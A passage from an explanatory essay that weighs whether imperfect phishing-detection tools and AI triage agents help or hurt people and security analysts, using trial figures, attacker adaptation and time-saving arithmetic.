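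The break-even formula requires the error rate on the messages people will receive. A published average comes from messages collected earlier, and attackers have no reason to send a representative sample of those because they gain by sending what gets through. An attacker who finds one version of a message that a tool accepts can send it to thousands of people, and for all of them the tool's miss rate is 100%.

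Suppose a tool misses 5% of ordinary attacks, well below the 17% threshold from the Microsoft trial. If attackers chose 13% of all attacks because the tool misses them, the overall miss rate reaches 17% and the tool no longer helps people detect attacks, even though it still scores 95% on the old collection.

In Litvak's benchmark, models given the domain-matching instructions missed about 15% of ordinary phishing but 57% of infrastructure phishing. If analysts responded to those misses as analysts did in the Microsoft trial, the models' verdicts would lower analysts' detection of infrastructure phishing by about 14 percentage points. The drop could be smaller if unaided analysts also found these attacks hard to recognise.

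*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Security companies tune such systems to limit false alarms, which lets more attacks through. The paper cites one company that counted more than 9,000 evasions in a month. That figure shows that evasion is routine, but it can't be converted to a miss rate without the total number of attacks.

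The detector compared each page's appearance with the sites of known brands. Its confidence on the test pages had been too low to block them automatically, but company analysts later confirmed that the pages were phishing. The researchers showed 126 people screenshots of 18 of these pages and two genuine ones. Participants rated their agreement that each screenshot showed a popular brand's webpage, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The survey's title didn't mention phishing.

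The phishing pages had an average score of about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. Overall, IT experts were more suspicious than other people, but not of the first four pages, most of which were very good copies. People who knew a brand were slightly more likely to accept an imitation of its site. The crudest page, which looked little like the original, averaged about 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women.

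The question may have inflated these ratings, since someone could agree that a page showed PayPal's branding without considering whether PayPal had made it. People also saw the best imitations first and most of the crude ones later, so they may have become suspicious partly because they had seen so many pages. But the experiment suggests that software and people often miss the same well-made attacks.

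The harm a wrong report adds depends on how many people would have been fooled without it. Nobody in the experiment saw a verdict, so the ratings are closer to an unaided baseline. If nearly everyone accepts a perfect copy of a login page, a false all-clear can add little harm. It could do much more damage on a crude page that the software missed but most people would have recognised. Draganovic and colleagues recommend that companies first fix the misses that also fool people, which makes sense if people see no report. Where the tool displays an all-clear, missed crude pages deserve attention too, because the report can lead people to fall for an attack they would otherwise have recognised.

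### The case for imperfect tools

Correct reports can help so much that a tool stays useful even when it makes serious errors. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) measured how employees responded to simulated phishing emails with and without a warning at the top. Employees who got no warnings clicked 3,964 times, those who got short warnings 1,427 times, and those who got detailed warnings 1,289 times. After clicking, they took 2,994 dangerous actions without warnings, 998 with short ones and 893 with detailed ones. If the groups were of similar size, warnings prevented about two thirds of the dangerous actions.

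All of those warnings were right, so the figures measure only the gain. Only a large loss would cancel it. Suppose a tool warns about 80% of attacks, with the same effect, and leaves the other 20% unmarked. The benefit would disappear only if employees fell for the unmarked attacks more than three and a half times as often as they would with no tool. That can't happen if more than about 27% of them would fall for these attacks without the tool, because the rate would have to exceed 100%.

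Experiments on visual search have produced similar results. According to *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people are typically more accurate with imperfect automation than with no aid, but less accurate than with a perfect one.

Not every phishing tool achieves such gains. In *Lending a Hand* (Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues, 2026), 453 people classified emails with or without support systems like those in email programs. The systems made no significant difference to accuracy, although people liked them and considered them helpful. Hovering over links and seeing context such as a contact list affected people's answers more. If a tool has so little benefit, even a very low error rate would make it worse than no tool, and its popularity would not be evidence to the contrary.

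An agent helps security teams largely by saving time. Suppose a team receives 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them attacks. At the average speed of the unaided analysts in the Microsoft trial, the team would need about 39 hours to read them all and would catch roughly 98 attacks. If an agent with 80% precision and recall closed the emails it classified as harmless, analysts would read only the 120 it flagged and catch about 84 attacks. A team with enough time to read everything would therefore catch more attacks without the agent.

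In eight hours, unaided analysts would review about 205 emails and catch around 20 attacks. With the agent, they could review every alarm in that time and catch about 84. The unaided team would need more than 33 hours to match that. Bono suggests that organisations may previously have put little effort into reported emails because the work turned up so few attacks. If so, eight hours is the more realistic comparison.

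The advantage could remain even if attackers adapted. If the agent's recall fell to 43%, the detection rate for infrastructure phishing in Litvak's benchmark, analysts would still catch about 45 attacks in the day, more than twice as many as without the agent. Whether using the agent is worthwhile depends on which attacks it closes, since one well-aimed request for a bank transfer could cost more than all the other attacks combined.
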